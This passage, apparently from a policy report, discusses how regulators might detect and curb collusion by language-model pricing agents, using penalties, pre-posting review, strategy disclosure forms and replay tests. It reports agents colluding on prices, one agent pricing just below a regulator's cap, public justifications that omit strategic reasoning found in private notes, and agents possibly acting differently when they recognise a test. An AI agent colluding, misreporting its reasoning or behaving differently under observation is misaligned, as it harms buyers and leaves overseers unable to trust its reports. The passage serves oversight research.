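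Other rules punish high prices directly. Garra compared a warning with a penalty, using two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents and the profit wording from Fish and colleagues. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the agents averaged 0.57 without regulation. A warning in the prompt that the market was monitored lowered this to 0.24, and the penalty lowered it to 0.08. Because the study used only one model and seven runs per condition, the ranking is more credible than the exact figures.

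The penalty grew with each firm's accumulated overcharge and with the regulator's chance of detecting it. Garra subtracted the penalty from the profits that the agents saw, without telling them why, and found no sign in their plans that they had noticed a regulator. Real fines arrive years later, if at all, so to get the same effect a firm would have to deduct expected fines from the profit figures its agent reads. Few firms would do so voluntarily.

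Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also found that rules with consequences worked better than instructions. They ran quantity-setting markets 90 times in each condition. Half of the runs showed severe collusion, and a written ban in the prompt made no reliable difference. When they published a list of sanctions and used software to monitor market outcomes and apply the sanctions automatically, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. The sanctions and the collusion score both depended on the structure of the market, so the agents could still have overcharged in some way that neither captured.

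These weak results for written bans contrast with Keppo and colleagues' test, where an explicit instruction not to collude brought prices almost down to cost. The CMA's advice to add such an instruction is easy to follow, but a firm would have to test whether the instruction works on its own model.

### Reviewing prices before they take effect

A reviewer could inspect each price before an agent posts it. *Oversight is Not Compliance* (Anto and Vazquez, 2026) compared three kinds of review in a market with two sellers. The reviewer either only logged the agent's decisions, gave the agent one chance to revise its price, or vetoed prices.

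The best method depended on the model. A veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's price to the competitive level. A request for revision worked best on DeepSeek-Chat V3, whose price fell below that level. GPT-5.4 mini's price stayed above it whatever the reviewer did. An authority that chose its method after testing one model could therefore choose the wrong method for another model.

The agents' notes suggest that they understood the reviewer differently. GPT-5.4 mini treated the price cap as a hard limit and priced just below it, while Claude described the lower price as something it had discovered about the market on its own. As GPT's behaviour suggests, a cap that every seller knows is itself shared context. If the regulator sets it too high, it gives the sellers a focal point above the competitive price.

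Overseers can learn from logs but can't take them at face value. Anto and Vazquez compared agents' private notes, their public justifications and a standard form on which the agents disclosed their strategy. The form was the most informative, but none of the three reliably showed how an agent was interpreting the rules. Some public justifications left out strategic reasoning that appeared in the notes, and the notes were sometimes unclear.

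### Replaying the same inputs

An authority can learn more by running the agents again than by reading their explanations. No authority appears to have published such a test, but researchers already have the methods. Fish and colleagues returned agents to an earlier round with altered notes, and Ezaki and colleagues compared groups with shared and private identifiers. Glad notes that every query to a language model pricing assistant leaves a log. To rerun the agents, an authority would need firms to keep the full text the agent read, the model version and the settings.

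The authority would first run each firm's agent many times on the same past situations and record how often their choices match. It would then calculate how often they would match if the agents chose independently at the same overall rates. Finally, it would change one shared input at a time, for only one agent, and see how much less often their choices match.

Suppose two petrol stations each use an agent to decide every morning whether to raise the price. Both agents read the wholesale cost and a bulletin that gives the typical pump price. The four situations below are equally common, and the agents make separate random draws.

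| Wholesale cost | Typical price in the bulletin | Chance that each agent raises its price |
|---|---|---|
| Up | High | 95% |
| Up | Low | 65% |
| Unchanged | High | 35% |
| Unchanged | Low | 5% |

Each agent raises its price half the time overall, so independent choices would match 50% of the time. In the replay, the agents match 90.5% of the time in the top and bottom rows (0.95² + 0.05²) and 54.5% in the middle two (0.65² + 0.35²). The average is 72.5%, 22.5 percentage points more than independent choices would produce.

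The authority now gives each agent its own randomly chosen bulletin and keeps the wholesale cost the same for both. When the cost is up, each agent raises its price 80% of the time on average, so they match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and they match equally often when the cost is unchanged. If the authority instead gives them the same bulletin and separately chosen costs, they match 54.5% of the time. The common cost therefore accounts for 18 of the 22.5 points and the bulletin for 4.5.

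Even 1,000 pairs of runs for each arrangement would barely separate a match rate of 72.5% from one of 68%. Testing one agent at a time takes fewer runs. With its own costs held fixed, each agent is 30 percentage points more likely to raise its price when the typical price is high, and 100 runs of each version would show that clearly. The authority can then use the two agents' rates to calculate how often they would match.

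The replay has measured only correlation so far. To look for coordination, the authority could add a line telling one agent that its rival no longer receives the bulletin. If the agent then stops following the bulletin, it was following it because of the rival. The authority could also edit the record to show a price cut by the rival and see whether the agent retaliates. Neither test would show that the price was above the competitive level or that anyone had broken the law.

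There are practical obstacles as well. Developers retire old models, so the agent that produced a log may no longer be available. An agent may recognise a test and behave differently. Replaying single decisions also misses slow changes, such as the fall in prices that took Keystone's agents 500 rounds. And the authority would have to run each firm's agent separately so that the test doesn't pass confidential data between rivals.

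### When rivals ought to move together

Cost increases common to all sellers will be the main source of false alarms. In the linear example, a rise in unit cost from 1 to 2 lifts the competitive price from 4 to 4.67. A regulator who missed the cost increase and kept the old benchmarks would place the sellers 44% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. A penalty like Garra's would punish them for passing on the higher cost. The CMA screens markets for algorithmic collusion, but it treats the results as one part of the evidence, not a substitute for legal and economic analysis.

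High agreement can also mean that everyone has received good information. If a manufacturer announces that a batch of medicine is contaminated, every pharmacy's agent should stop selling it within minutes. A rule that penalised agreement, or that required some agents to use a different source, would leave some of the medicine on sale. Agreement also helped in Ross and colleagues' simulation, where prices became more accurate because all the agents traded on accurate news about a share's value.

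Restricting information can help buyers, though. In the linear example, competing sellers that lost their separate forecasts would charge 4 whether demand was weak or strong. Consumer surplus would rise from 40 to 45, because buyers would get a lower price when they want the goods most, and each seller's average profit would fall from 20 to 18. This example assumes that sellers can always serve more customers. A hotel has a fixed number of rooms, and if it doesn't know that a busy weekend is coming, they go to whoever books first.
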